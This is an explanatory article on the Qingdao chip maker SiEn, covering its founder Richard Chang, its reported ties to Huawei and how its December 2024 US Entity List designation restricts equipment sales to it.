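# Qingdao SiEn (芯恩): the Huawei-linked chip maker and US export controls

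## The company, its founder and the shared factory model

SiEn (Qingdao) Integrated Circuits (芯恩, Xin'en) is a chip maker in Qingdao, a port city in the eastern Chinese province of Shandong. Richard Chang, an engineer whom the mainland press calls Zhang Rujing, founded it in 2018 with money from the city. He had earlier founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest contract chip maker in mainland China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added SiEn to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by US export rules.

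SiEn is a regional company whose first product was a power chip, but it has drawn a lot of attention because of its reported links to Huawei. Huawei is best known for telecoms equipment and phones, but it also designs processors, including some for AI. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and in 2020 cut it off from the foreign factories that had made its chips. A Chinese factory would defeat the purpose of these restrictions if it secretly made Huawei's chips while buying US equipment under its own name. News reports and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of the US chip industry, included SiEn in a group of factories that they said served Huawei. One of the news reports described talks between SiEn and Huawei.

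### Wafers, nodes and the US threshold

A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the disc into chips. SiEn planned to use 8-inch and 12-inch wafers (200 and 300 millimetres across). A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so it yields many more chips, but a 12-inch line costs much more to build. The most advanced factories all use 12-inch wafers, but so do many that make ordinary chips, so wafer size is a poor guide to how advanced the chips are.

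The process node, a label in nanometres for a generation of chipmaking technology, is the better guide. Smaller numbers mean more advanced technology. The number once matched a physical dimension of the transistor but no longer does, so one company's 16 nm can be roughly equivalent to another's 14 nm.

Those two numbers matter because of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Since October 2022, BIS has treated logic chips (which process data rather than store it) at 16/14 nm or below as advanced. A Chinese factory that makes such chips cannot get US equipment for them without a licence. A factory that stays at 28 nm or above can buy US equipment much more freely, unless BIS has put it on the Entity List.

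Factories also differ in whose chips they make. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed; Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest. An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Texas Instruments, designs, makes, packages and sells its own. Chang insisted that SiEn was not a plain foundry, which would serve whichever companies placed orders.

### Chang before Qingdao

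Chang described his career in a May 2019 interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper, published with a profile as *芯恩* (2019). He joined Texas Instruments in 1977, spent eight years in research and development, and then oversaw building and running ten factories in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Italy and Taiwan. After taking early retirement in 1997, he ran a Taiwanese foundry, which TSMC bought. In April 2000 he set up SMIC in Shanghai with more than 300 people from Taiwan and over 100 from the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea. He equipped its first three 8-inch lines with cheap second-hand machines.

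Some of what SMIC wanted to buy was American and needed an export licence. According to The Paper, Chang lobbied for the licences around the United States, got five major American churches to vouch for his character (he is a Christian), and promised that SMIC's products would serve only commercial purposes and never military ones. SMIC got the licences. The profile is sympathetic to Chang, so its account calls for some caution. Even if accurate, the promise has little bearing on SiEn. Chang made it for another company, long before SiEn existed, and it concerned military use, so a foundry making phone processors for Huawei would not have broken it.

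A legal fight with TSMC ended Chang's time at SMIC. TSMC sued in December 2003 over patents and trade secrets, and SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, alleging that SMIC had broken the settlement. In November 2009 SMIC lost in a California court and agreed to pay another $200 million and hand over 10% of its shares. SMIC announced that Chang was resigning for personal reasons. Chang, who considers this the one real setback of his career, says that the settlement required him to leave and that SMIC's engineers had done wrong without his knowledge.

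After working in LED lighting, Chang founded Zing Semiconductor in Shanghai in 2014. Zing makes the 12-inch wafers on which chips are built, and it took on a state project to supply them for 40 to 28 nm chips. (The United States later put SMIC and Zing on the Entity List too.) He stepped down as general manager in June 2017, when shares in the company changed hands, but stayed on the board.

### Thirty design companies and one factory

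By November 2017, Lien's *SMIC founder to set up new CIDM in China* had reported the founder's next plan, a "commune IDM", or CIDM.

Making the case for the shared factory model to The Paper, Chang said that China had needed foundries first, because in the 1980s and 1990s the mainland's few hundred design companies had to send their designs abroad for manufacture. By 2019 SMIC was well established and the country had more than a thousand design companies, but it lacked IDMs, which Chang thought were more profitable. TSMC, the best foundry in the world, earned a gross margin of about 50%, while Texas Instruments, an IDM with processes mostly between 180 and 40 nm, had earned more than 65% in 2018.

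The big IDMs employ thousands of design engineers. Chang reckoned that he needed at least a thousand, more than a start-up could hope to hire, so he planned to bring in design companies from the United States, Korea, Europe, Taiwan and mainland China as partners. These companies averaged 40 to 50 engineers each, so about thirty of them would provide 1,200 to 1,500, enough for the design department of a respectable IDM.

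An August 2021 article from SMM, a Chinese market-information firm, describes how the model would be financed (its machine-translated title is *Qingdao state-owned equity semiconductor company Xinen Tupu 8-inch factory CIDM model goal*). Design companies, makers of finished goods and the chip manufacturer would invest together through joint ventures. SiEn would choose its customers before building the plant and develop the manufacturing process around their products, so that it would have sales as soon as the plant was finished.

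Chang's case for tying a design company to one factory rests on the difference between digital and analogue chips. A digital chip tolerates small variations, and its designer mostly wants more transistors in less space, which means using the newest node. An analogue chip handles continuous signals such as sound, radio waves or electric current, and if one capacitor comes out slightly too large or too small, the whole chip behaves differently. Analogue designers therefore like to have their own production line, with a process tailored to their product. Chang said that mixed-signal, analogue and power chips need stability and reliability rather than 7 nm or 14 nm processes. One of his examples was gallium nitride, a material for the high-power chips in 5G equipment, where the good suppliers were all IDMs.

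He chose Qingdao for much the same reasons. The appliance makers Haier, Hisense and Aucma are there, along with the audio company Goertek, and there are electric car plants elsewhere in Shandong. These companies bought standard chips on the open market, and SiEn could make them custom ones. A foundry benefits from being near its customers, the design companies, in Shanghai, Beijing or the Pearl River Delta, but an IDM should be near the companies that put its chips into products. Chang answered the objection that chips cost almost nothing to ship by saying he wanted the engineers close enough to talk. He answered the objection that the best people prefer Shanghai by citing the memory maker Micron, which has thrived in Boise, Idaho, because the engineers who like it there never leave.

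A semiconductor investor quoted by SMM dismissed CIDM as a concept used to hype the project in its early days, and thought the company should now play it down. Chang complained that some officials could not see how CIDM differed from a foundry. Reporters also missed the difference. Lien called the planned company a foundry house, and the South China Morning Post's Pan called it a foundry in *SMIC founder in timely comeback as his new China fab ramps up* (2021). An executive at GigaDevice, a Chinese designer of flash memory, told Pan that his company had begun cooperating with SiEn some months earlier. It is hard to tell from the outside whether GigaDevice was a partner in Chang's sense or just a customer.

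It is also unclear whether the model makes Huawei a more or less likely customer. Chang told The Paper that most Chinese design companies were small, and named HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, as an exception. CIDM was designed for the small companies, but a factory that chooses its customers in advance and fits its process to them would also suit a large customer looking for a new supplier. Huawei, which makes 5G equipment, can use power and radio chips made at old nodes.

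### From the ceremony to the first wafers

According to SMM, the founding shareholders in April 2018 were an investment partnership named after the company, two Qingdao development-zone committees and Aucma's holding group, which the city owns. A launch ceremony followed in May. Reports disagree about the project's planned cost. The Paper reported about RMB 18 billion in 2019. In 2021, SMM reported RMB 21.8 billion, including 8.1 billion for the first phase, while JW Insights, a chip industry news service, reported around RMB 15 billion in total and 7.8 billion for the first phase. The totals probably differ more than the first-phase figures because the later phases were still only plans.

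SiEn fell behind schedule early. According to JW Insights, Chang had planned to start initial production by the end of 2019 and reach full capacity in 2022, but the pandemic and other problems delayed the project. The city continued to fund it. In March 2020 Aucma and a Shanghai investment manager agreed to set up an RMB 3 billion fund for the first phase, and in May SiEn approved a capital increase of RMB 2.855 billion from an investment partnership, mainly to speed up the 8-inch factory. By November an Aucma subsidiary had taken over that partnership's stake. The worldwide chip shortage of late 2020 then gave everyone a reason to move faster.

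SiEn took its first order in late June 2021 and finished the first batch, of power chips, on 3 July. On 2 August it announced that its 8-inch factory was in production. Sources told JW Insights that the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, had reached 90%, and that a second, more complex batch had done as well. SiEn had over 1,000 employees by then, more than 300 of them industry veterans.

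These numbers may be unreliable. A member of SiEn's marketing department told a Chinese newspaper that the company had not confirmed the press accounts and that some details were wrong, but said that test production for early customers had begun. A 90% yield on power chips, if accurate, is a good start for a new factory but is not evidence of skill at advanced nodes.

The 12-inch line was more relevant to US controls. JW Insights gave 15 August 2021 as its production start date, and Pan's industry sources said it was in testing that month, so both accounts describe a line that was about to open.

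### Did SiEn aim at 14 nm?

In the plan that SMM describes, the 12-inch line would make low-power logic and radio chips at 40 to 28 nm, well short of the US threshold. The 8-inch line, for high-power and mixed-signal chips, would be even further from it. Only the third line, for photomasks, would reach the threshold. It would make these plates, which carry the circuit pattern for each layer of a chip, for nodes from 180 nm down to 14 nm. A company can make 14 nm masks without being able to make the transistors, so this alone proves little, though it suggests that someone at SiEn was thinking about 14 nm.

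In March 2019, Chang said openly that SiEn's second phase was aimed at 14 nm and below. Two months later, he told The Paper that analogue and power chips did not need such processes. The March remark appears in *The Xinen Project Went Smoothly* (2019), from 爱集微, the Chinese news service that also publishes JW Insights. The second phase would consist of two fabs with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, and some of SiEn's staff already had experience of 14 nm production. Chang also mentioned a technology transfer agreement with a large European IDM, which he did not name, and more than 30 cooperating design companies, 21 of which had signed up as partners.

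The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about what a certain kind of chip requires and the other is about what a later factory might make. Still, someone who read only the interview would conclude that SiEn had no interest in advanced nodes, when in March 2019 it did. No US rule prevented it from pursuing them at the time, as the 16/14 nm threshold came more than three years later.

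Money was an obstacle, since an advanced fab of the size Chang had in mind costs about $10 billion, several times SiEn's entire planned investment. The reports from 2021 describe production on mature processes and mention no second phase under construction. TREA, a patent database, lists US applications from SiEn for a type of bipolar transistor, published in 2022, and a high-voltage device, published in 2024. These fit a company working on power and analogue chips, though two applications are a small sample given that SiEn had filed 259 by July 2021. Phase two seems never to have been funded, though a 12-inch line at 28 nm would have given SiEn some of the staff and equipment for a later attempt.

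Since then, Chang has come to favor mature nodes in his public statements. In DIGITIMES Asia's *China's semiconductor godfather warns against 2nm fixation* (2026), he argues that advanced nodes meet less than 20% of world demand for chips and that Chinese companies should look for neglected niches in the rest of the market.

### Owners, customers and Chang's exit

By then Chang may have had nothing to do with SiEn for years. He was certainly in charge on 2 August 2021, when he addressed the staff. A year later, DIGITIMES's *SMIC founder reportedly sets up photomask materials firm in China* (2022) linked him to a new company in Zhejiang province, but he starts companies often, so this does not show that he had left SiEn. An account that he moved in 2022 to GTA Semiconductor, a chip maker in Shanghai, remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, he left before the SIA warned about Huawei's factories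 in 2023, and well before the listing. DIGITIMES Asia reports that he visited chip projects in Yangzhou and promoted a training academy in Shanghai in 2026, and does not mention SiEn. This is consistent with his having left, but does not show when. Chang's ideas explain why SiEn exists, but it would be rash to infer its conduct in 2023 or 2024 from his biography.

The city's role is much better documented. In August 2021, Pan put the stake of Qingdao's state-assets commission at 67%, while SMM put the Aucma subsidiary's stake alone at 57.1%, so the higher figure presumably includes other city bodies. In April 2023, Qinluhongchuang Technology subscribed about RMB 2.04 billion for 20.24% of the shares, as Li reported in *Chinese IC company Sien IDM receives new funding in Qingdao City* (2023), and SiEn's registered capital rose to RMB 10.07 billion. The new shareholder also appears to belong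 to the city. Aucma's subsidiary increased its contribution and held 57.09%, which gave the two a combined stake of just over 77%.

Li took these figures from Tianyancha, a platform that republishes Chinese company registrations, which cover shareholders, capital and dates. Huawei would appear in the registrations if it had bought SiEn shares under its own name. It is not among the shareholders named in these reports, but they leave almost 23% of the shares unaccounted for. The registrations would not show whether SiEn made chips for Huawei, even if Huawei's orders filled its 12-inch line, and an unlisted company does not have to disclose its customers. The only customer or partner named in the 2021 reports was GigaDevice, identified by an executive who was not authorized to discuss it.

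## What news reports and the industry association said about Huawei

### Talks in January 2021

The earliest of the reports, Nikkei's *Huawei ramps up chip investment in fight for survival* (13 January 2021), appeared more than five months before SiEn took its first order. A single unnamed source told Nikkei that Huawei was in talks to invest in SiEn and that the Qingdao government supported the deal. Huawei declined to comment, and SiEn did not respond.

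The claim was plausible at the time because the US had just cut Huawei off from the factories that made its chips, and Huawei was quickly buying stakes in Chinese suppliers. According to KrASIA, a business news site that republished the Nikkei article, Huawei's venture capital arm, Hubble, had invested in 25 technology companies since April 2019, 18 of them in 2020. The source for the SiEn talks also said local officials were helping Huawei look for targets. Nikkei thought SiEn would give Huawei design, production, packaging and testing in one place, which is roughly how Chang advertised the shared factory model.

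Huawei's stakes in these companies ranged from 3% to 15%, so a similar deal would have made it a minority shareholder in a company that the city controlled.

There is no sign that the investment followed. Pan mentioned the talks again in August 2021, citing Nikkei, and reported no completed deal. The shareholder that SMM named that month belonged to the city, as did those in the 2023 registrations. Nikkei had counted Hubble's holdings using Qichacha, a business database, so a purchase through Hubble would probably have appeared there too. An investment can't be ruled out entirely, because the published accounts leave 23% of SiEn's shares unexplained, and a stake of 3% to 15% would fit within that.

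### The SIA's five factories

In April 2023 the SIA gave its members a presentation on the Chinese chip industry, which Bloomberg saw and reported on in August. According to the Reuters summary in Business Recorder, *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the SIA said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022 with an estimated $30 billion in state funding, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three others. The trade publication DCD reported that the money came from the central government and from Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. The $30 billion was for Huawei's whole effort, and none of these accounts gives a figure for SiEn or names Qingdao as a funder.

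The SIA worried that Huawei could get equipment through factories it bought or built under other companies' names. Huawei could not buy even machines for older chips without a licence, and BIS rarely grants one. A factory under another company's name could order the machines, and the supplier would see an ordinary customer.

American suppliers have a duty to know their customers. *Huawei To Dodge US Sanctions With 'Secret' Network Of Chip Factories* (2023), published by the financial blog ZeroHedge under its house pseudonym, Durden, quotes Bloomberg's explanation of how far that duty goes. A supplier must investigate a suspicious order, such as one for a machine that does not fit the buyer's stated needs. Without such a red flag, the lawyer Kevin Wolf told Bloomberg, the supplier need not look beyond what the customer tells it. A factory that said it made microcontrollers, and ordered machines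 suitable for making them, could therefore obtain those machines without anyone breaching the duty. But Bloomberg was describing what Huawei might be able to do, and the published accounts identify no machine that reached Huawei through SiEn.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists the five factories, their products and Huawei's supposed role at each. Two of the factories were already on the Entity List.

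| Factory | Products | Huawei's reported role | On the Entity List in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiEn, Qingdao | Microcontrollers at 28 to 180 nm; power chips | Acquired the plant | No |
| Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) | Ordinary DRAM (working memory) | Acquired the plant | Yes |
| Pengxinwei (PXW), Shenzhen | Image sensors and radio chips | Helping to build | Yes |
| Pensun (PST), Shenzhen | Logic chips at 28 and 40 nm | Helping to build | No |
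| SwaySure, Shenzhen | Memory for cars, electronics and wearables | Future customer | No |

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer on one chip, like the one in a washing machine. SiEn's line therefore looked much as it had in 2021, and Tom's Hardware concluded that Huawei could not make advanced processors at any of the five. Huawei could get ordinary chips there, which it also needs in large numbers. Nobody had yet accused SiEn of making AI chips.

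The word "acquired" is hard to reconcile with SiEn's own record. In April 2023, the month of the presentation, two shareholders that appear to belong to Qingdao held just over 77% of SiEn, so Huawei had not bought the company. It might have bought or leased one of SiEn's plants, which would not show up among the shareholders, and Tom's Hardware did write of facilities acquired *from* SiEn. Bloomberg used the looser word "backing" for Huawei's role in five plants, located mainly around Shenzhen, about 1,600 km from Qingdao.

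Huawei did not respond, according to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023). BIS responded with a statement, which appears in Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*. It said that, given the restrictions on "Huawei, Fujian Jinhua, PXW and others", it was no surprise that they had sought state support to develop their own technology, and that BIS would "not hesitate to take appropriate action". BIS had already listed the two factories it named, Fujian Jinhua and PXW. It neither confirmed nor denied anything about SiEn.

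The SIA told Bloomberg that several media outlets had reported these developments months earlier and that it had only highlighted the news at a meeting about market trends. By its own account, the association got its information from press reports. This matters because its members include companies that sell machines to Chinese factories, such as Applied Materials and the Dutch firm ASML, and readers might otherwise assume that it had learned about SiEn from their orders.

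The SIA did not say which papers. For SiEn, the obvious candidate is Nikkei's January 2021 article, although "months" is an odd word for a gap of more than two years. If that was the source, a possible minority investment was later described as an acquisition. The SIA may also have known more than it admitted, since an association whose members sell to Chinese factories has a reason not to look like an informer.

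The SIA's members had conflicting commercial interests, which makes bias less of a concern. Chip makers such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC stood to gain if the US government held back Chinese competitors, which had at least 23 factories in development according to the same presentation. But equipment makers stood to lose sales, and only a month before Bloomberg's article the SIA had publicly urged the government not to impose further restrictions. Bloomberg suggested that the association wanted to warn its members about customers with hidden ties to Huawei, which seems at least as likely as wanting to get SiEn blacklisted.

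### From the presentation to a planned blacklist

A week after Bloomberg's article, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Many people in Washington had thought China could not make such a chip. Pressure for new listings grew. On 8 March 2024, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Blacklisting CXMT to Further Curb China's Chip Advance* (2024) reported that BIS was considering sanctions on the memory maker ChangXin and five other unnamed companies.

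Twelve days later Bloomberg named SiEn, SwaySure and PST as companies that could be added to the list, citing people familiar with the matter, who said that officials had made no final decision. The full text appears in Air Freight News' *US weighs sanctioning Huawei's secretive Chinese chip network*. BIS and the White House declined to comment, and the Chinese companies did not respond. The next day a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry urged the United States "not to take wrong actions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Warns US Against Possible New Export Controls on Chip Firms* (2024).

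Bloomberg's report was a good guide to what officials were planning, because people inside a government know its plans, and BIS did list SiEn nine months later. It is a much poorer guide to SiEn itself. Bloomberg's sources said that most of the companies under consideration came from the SIA's presentation, and that it was unclear whether the Commerce Department had any other evidence linking them to Huawei. They added that the department did not necessarily need proof of past wrongdoing, because it may list a business that poses a future risk to national security. One source voiced a specific concern about companies acting as proxies to get Huawei restricted equipment, but it applied to two toolmakers, Pengjin and SiCarrier.

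In an October 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which studies competition with China's ruling Communist Party, wrote that Huawei's "clandestine chip network appears to include" SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu (an earlier name of PST). They cited Bloomberg's August 2023 article for this claim.

They also pointed out that former Huawei executives led SwaySure, and that the Shenzhen state investment group that controlled PXW, which was already on the Entity List, also backed SwaySure and Pengxinxu. They reasoned that if BIS had found a risk that PXW would divert goods, its sister companies carried the same risk. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover SiEn, which belongs to a different city and isn't a sister company of PXW. The letter contains nothing more about SiEn.

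The committee's leaders also wrote that news reports had "repeatedly described" the firms' connections with Huawei. That was true, but for SiEn the repetition adds little evidence. The SIA credited the press, Bloomberg credited the SIA, the officials' list drew mostly on the SIA's names, and Congress then cited Bloomberg. All four appearances of the claim between 2023 and 2024 might therefore repeat a single original claim.

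### The task force and 14 nm

A later Nikkei Asia article, *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, reported that a special Huawei task force had supported SiEn for the previous two years. In that time, SiEn had built two more plants. It was now test-producing 14 nm chips and aiming for 7 nm, roughly the level SMIC had reached.

A copy of the Nikkei article posted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* is dated 18 December 2024. BIS had put SiEn on the Entity List on 2 December, and the article mentions the listing. BIS therefore cannot have relied on the article, and nobody can treat the listing as confirmation of an earlier Nikkei report. If Nikkei is right, however, the help it describes began around the end of 2022, well before the listing.

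Nikkei reported that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and KLA, and that it lent them to its production partners across China in such task forces. The engineers sat in on technical meetings and advised on problems that were holding up development or production. Nikkei attributed this general account to "multiple industry managers". It gave no source, named or unnamed, for its statements about SiEn, and neither SiEn nor Huawei replied to questions.

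This kind of help would suit a factory trying to move from 28 nm to 14 nm. At 28 nm, transistors lie flat on the silicon. At 16/14 nm, most manufacturers switch to FinFETs, in which the channel carrying the current stands up like a fin and the gate controlling it wraps around three sides. The switch adds new manufacturing steps and new ways for wafers to be ruined, and engineers who have already made it elsewhere can save a company years. Moving to 14 nm would also take SiEn across the US export-control threshold, so the company would have needed a licence for American equipment meant for that work whether or not it was on the Entity List.

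A factory in test production may still be years from having anything to sell, because it runs trial wafers to find out what is going wrong. Nikkei gave no yield or volume and did not say who had designed the chips.

The two new plants resemble the second phase that Chang described in March 2019, which also consisted of two fabs, for 14 nm and below. Huawei's support may have revived that plan, which had seemed dead for lack of money. Or someone may have described the old plan to Nikkei as though SiEn had carried it out. Money is still a problem, since SiEn's registered capital in 2023, about $1.4 billion, would pay for a pilot line but not for two advanced fabs.

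Even so, Nikkei's report is probably the most informative. The task force, the additional plants and the test production do not appear in the published accounts of the SIA's presentation, so Nikkei presumably had its own sources.

A bolder claim from May 2025 is doubtful. *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, by Tsai and Li, relayed Korean media reports that Huawei controlled eleven factories through seven companies. Five of the factories were SiEn's, and SiEn was among the companies said to be capable of processes below 7 nm. Nikkei had reported only five months earlier that SiEn was testing a 14 nm process, and no factory advances that far in five months. The list of companies said to be capable of processes below 7 nm also includes SwaySure, which makes DRAM, and no company was making DRAM below about 10 nm. The count of five SiEn factories is also doubtful, since the company's 8-inch and 12-inch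 lines and the two new plants reported by Nikkei add up to four.

The Korean reports relied on unnamed insiders for the claim that Huawei controlled these companies. One said that everyone in the industry regarded them as Huawei's and that even factory workers talked about it. Such talk is some evidence, since employees often know whom they work for, but one would also expect to hear it after two years of headlines about a secret network.

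Nikkei's later reporting does not support the 7 nm story. *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei article that KrASIA republished in 2026, lists SMIC, Hua Hong (China's second-largest contract chip maker) and several Huawei-linked firms in the south, including PXW, among the companies preparing to make advanced chips. It does not mention SiEn. The omission is weak evidence, since Qingdao is in the north and the list is not presented as complete, but a third Chinese company close to 7 nm would have been worth mentioning.

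### Owner, investor, adviser or customer

The reports also disagree about Huawei's role at SiEn. Huawei was reported in January 2021 to be a possible investor, in August 2023 to have acquired a plant, and in December 2024 to be sending advisers. The Korean insiders thought Huawei ran SiEn. Writers often call SiEn "Huawei-linked", which is accurate but leaves Huawei's role unclear.

A task force in Qingdao is poor evidence that Huawei owned or controlled SiEn, because Huawei can invest in a company or work closely with it without doing either. Huawei has invested in more than 60 chip firms, but according to KrASIA's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*, it owns only 2% of HHCK, which makes packaging materials, and 4% of the optical chip maker Vertilite. It owns none of Empyrean, a maker of chip design software, though a source said that the two cooperate closely.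 Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* reports that three sources told Reuters Huawei was working on 7 nm technology with Hua Hong, an even better comparison with SiEn. None of these reports describes Hua Hong as a secret Huawei factory.

If Huawei owned the factory, every sale of an American machine to SiEn was in effect a sale to Huawei, which is what the SIA warned about. That would not be true if Huawei held only a few percent. Advice from Huawei to SiEn would not give Huawei any American machines, though it may give Huawei a better supplier.

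Of Huawei's possible ties to SiEn, buying chips has the least evidence but might matter most. Since 2020, chip makers that use American technology have needed a licence to supply Huawei, so a secret order could break US rules even if Huawei owned no part of the factory. But none of these reports identifies a chip that SiEn made for Huawei or an order that Huawei placed. Huawei presumably wanted something in return for lending the factory its engineers for two years, but what it got, if anything, is unknown.

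## What the US government determined in December 2024

Press reports disagreed about what Huawei was doing at SiEn, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the company's legal position by adding it to the Entity List on 2 December 2024. BIS published the decision three days later as *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of regulations.

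BIS published only a table entry on SiEn and a few sentences, most of which also cover nine other companies. The entry gives the name "Si'En Qingdao Co. Ltd.", two addresses in Qingdao and five aliases. The aliases include XinEn and SiEn (Qingdao) Integrated Circuits Co., Ltd., so BIS clearly meant this company.

### The stated ground

The rule added 140 organisations to the list, 136 of them under China. BIS added 110 of the 140, mostly suppliers of chipmaking machines, materials and design software, because they help develop or produce chips for military use. SiEn, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (called PST on the SIA's list) and the toolmaker SiCarrier belong to a separate group of ten that BIS added because of Huawei. According to BIS, the ten "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to support the Chinese government's goal of producing advanced-node chips at home, which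 would support military modernisation.

BIS's claim is about what SiEn might do. BIS did not write that SiEn had made a chip for Huawei, taken Huawei's money or reached 14 nm, and it did not call SiEn a military supplier. It linked SiEn to the military only indirectly, through Huawei and then the Chinese government's plans for domestic chips.

Near the start of the rule, BIS wrote that all the organisations in it are involved with advanced-node chips or chipmaking equipment, or have supported military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. BIS joined these descriptions with "and/or" and applied them to a gas supplier and two investment firms as well as SiEn, so it's unclear from this sentence which description fits SiEn.

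Among the other companies, BIS added two research firms, one of them part of SMIC, because they had acquired or tried to acquire American tools that might support advanced-node production at listed factories. It added four makers of test equipment because they might divert American goods to organisations on the list. The SIA had worried about diversion in 2023, but BIS did not cite it for SiEn. Officials may have suspected it anyway, since they needed only one ground for a listing, but the rule does not confirm that SiEn bought machines for Huawei.

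### How much evidence a listing needs

BIS may list an organisation if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts use almost the same words for the standard a police officer must meet to stop someone in the street, which is lower than the standard for an arrest. The standard was lower still in SiEn's case because the facts only had to support a significant risk.

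The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual requirement to give notice and invite comments, so SiEn had no right to respond beforehand.

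BIS published none of the facts behind the listing, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had any evidence beyond the SIA's presentation. Some departments on the committee have access to intelligence, so it would be a little surprising if their file on SiEn held only press reports, but the standard for listing does not require much evidence.

The rule also contains no claim that Huawei owns or controls SiEn. This omission has some significance because BIS lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as an alias of the toolmaker SiCarrier, which amounts to calling SiCarrier part of Huawei. None of SiEn's five aliases refers to Huawei.

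The addresses in the table also offer no support for the Korean insiders' view that Huawei ran SiEn. BIS lists SwaySure and Pengxinxu on the same three floors of a Shenzhen office building, which fits the congressional committee's description of them as sister companies. SiCarrier and PXW have addresses in what looks like the same Shenzhen industrial park. Both of SiEn's addresses are in Qingdao, and it shares neither with any of these companies. This is consistent with SiEn being an independent company that took Huawei's advice or orders, but it can't rule out that Huawei controlled SiEn from a distance.

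### What SiEn needs a licence for

Since 2 December 2024, suppliers have needed a licence to send SiEn anything subject to the EAR. That includes all American goods, wherever they are, even ordinary ones that aren't on the US control list, so a spare pump from an American company needs a licence just as an etching machine does.

The listing could also leave SiEn unable to use machines it already lawfully owned. Some chipmaking equipment runs on software that the supplier must periodically renew with a new key. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a supplier needs a licence to send a renewal key to a customer that has since been added to the Entity List, even if the machine itself needed no licence when it was sold.

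BIS reviews licence applications to supply SiEn under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason not to. It expected the whole rule, with its 140 additions, to produce only about 200 more applications a year, presumably because it thought most suppliers would stop selling rather than apply.

BIS marked SiEn's entry with Footnote 5 to restrict the company's purchases of machines from other countries. A restriction on American goods alone would have left SiEn free to buy many of them. BIS created the footnote in a companion rule issued the same day. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), that rule also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need.

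The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) usually don't cover a foreign-made machine if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. Footnote 5 removes that allowance for most chipmaking equipment going to a company marked with the footnote. A single American chip in the machine is then enough to bring it under the EAR, whatever the chip's value.

A manufacturer might try to get around this by replacing the American chip with one from, say, Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, or in plants whose essential equipment derives from them. Under the Footnote 5 version, a machine is covered if it contains a chip from such a plant. Most of the world's chip factories use American equipment, and almost every modern machine has a chip in its controls,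 so in practice few machines fall outside the rule.

The rule also requires that the seller know SiEn is involved. Under the text in force in August 2026, SiEn may be the buyer, the final user or an intermediate recipient. The rule also covers a part that a foreign company sells to a toolmaker, if the seller knows the part will go into a machine SiEn has ordered. By August 2026, the same provision also covered unlisted Chinese factories that make advanced-node logic or memory chips. Footnote 5 excludes some of the most advanced machines because a separate rule covers them for all of China.

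However, BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, most of them European. It did not exempt exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

### One machine from two countries

Suppose SiEn orders a deposition machine, which lays thin films of material on a wafer. It is an ordinary model for a 28 nm line, so the controls that cover all of China do not apply. A South Korean company builds it in Korea, and controlled American parts account for 5% of its value. One chip in the control unit comes from a factory in Taiwan that has American equipment.

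Before the listing, the Korean company could have sold SiEn this machine without a US licence, since 5% is well under the 25% limit. Under Footnote 5, the Taiwanese chip brings the whole machine under the EAR. SiEn is the buyer and South Korea is not exempt, so the Korean company needs a licence from BIS, which will probably refuse it.

If a Japanese company built an identical machine and shipped it from Japan, the chip would still bring the machine under the EAR. But Japan is exempt, so the company would not need an American licence under Footnote 5 and would have only Japanese law to consider. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, but an ordinary deposition machine would probably not be on it.

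The Japanese exemption has limits. If controlled American parts made up 30% of the machine's value, the machine would be subject to the EAR under the ordinary rule and would need a licence because SiEn is on the Entity List. An American machine stored in a Japanese warehouse would also need one.

The licence requirement for American goods took effect on 2 December 2024, but foreign suppliers did not have to comply with the Footnote 5 requirements until 31 December. The Korean company in the example could therefore still ship the machine for about four weeks. If the machine was already on a ship or plane under an existing order on 2 January 2025, it could continue to SiEn as long as it arrived by the end of that month.

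### Stricter terms for SiEn

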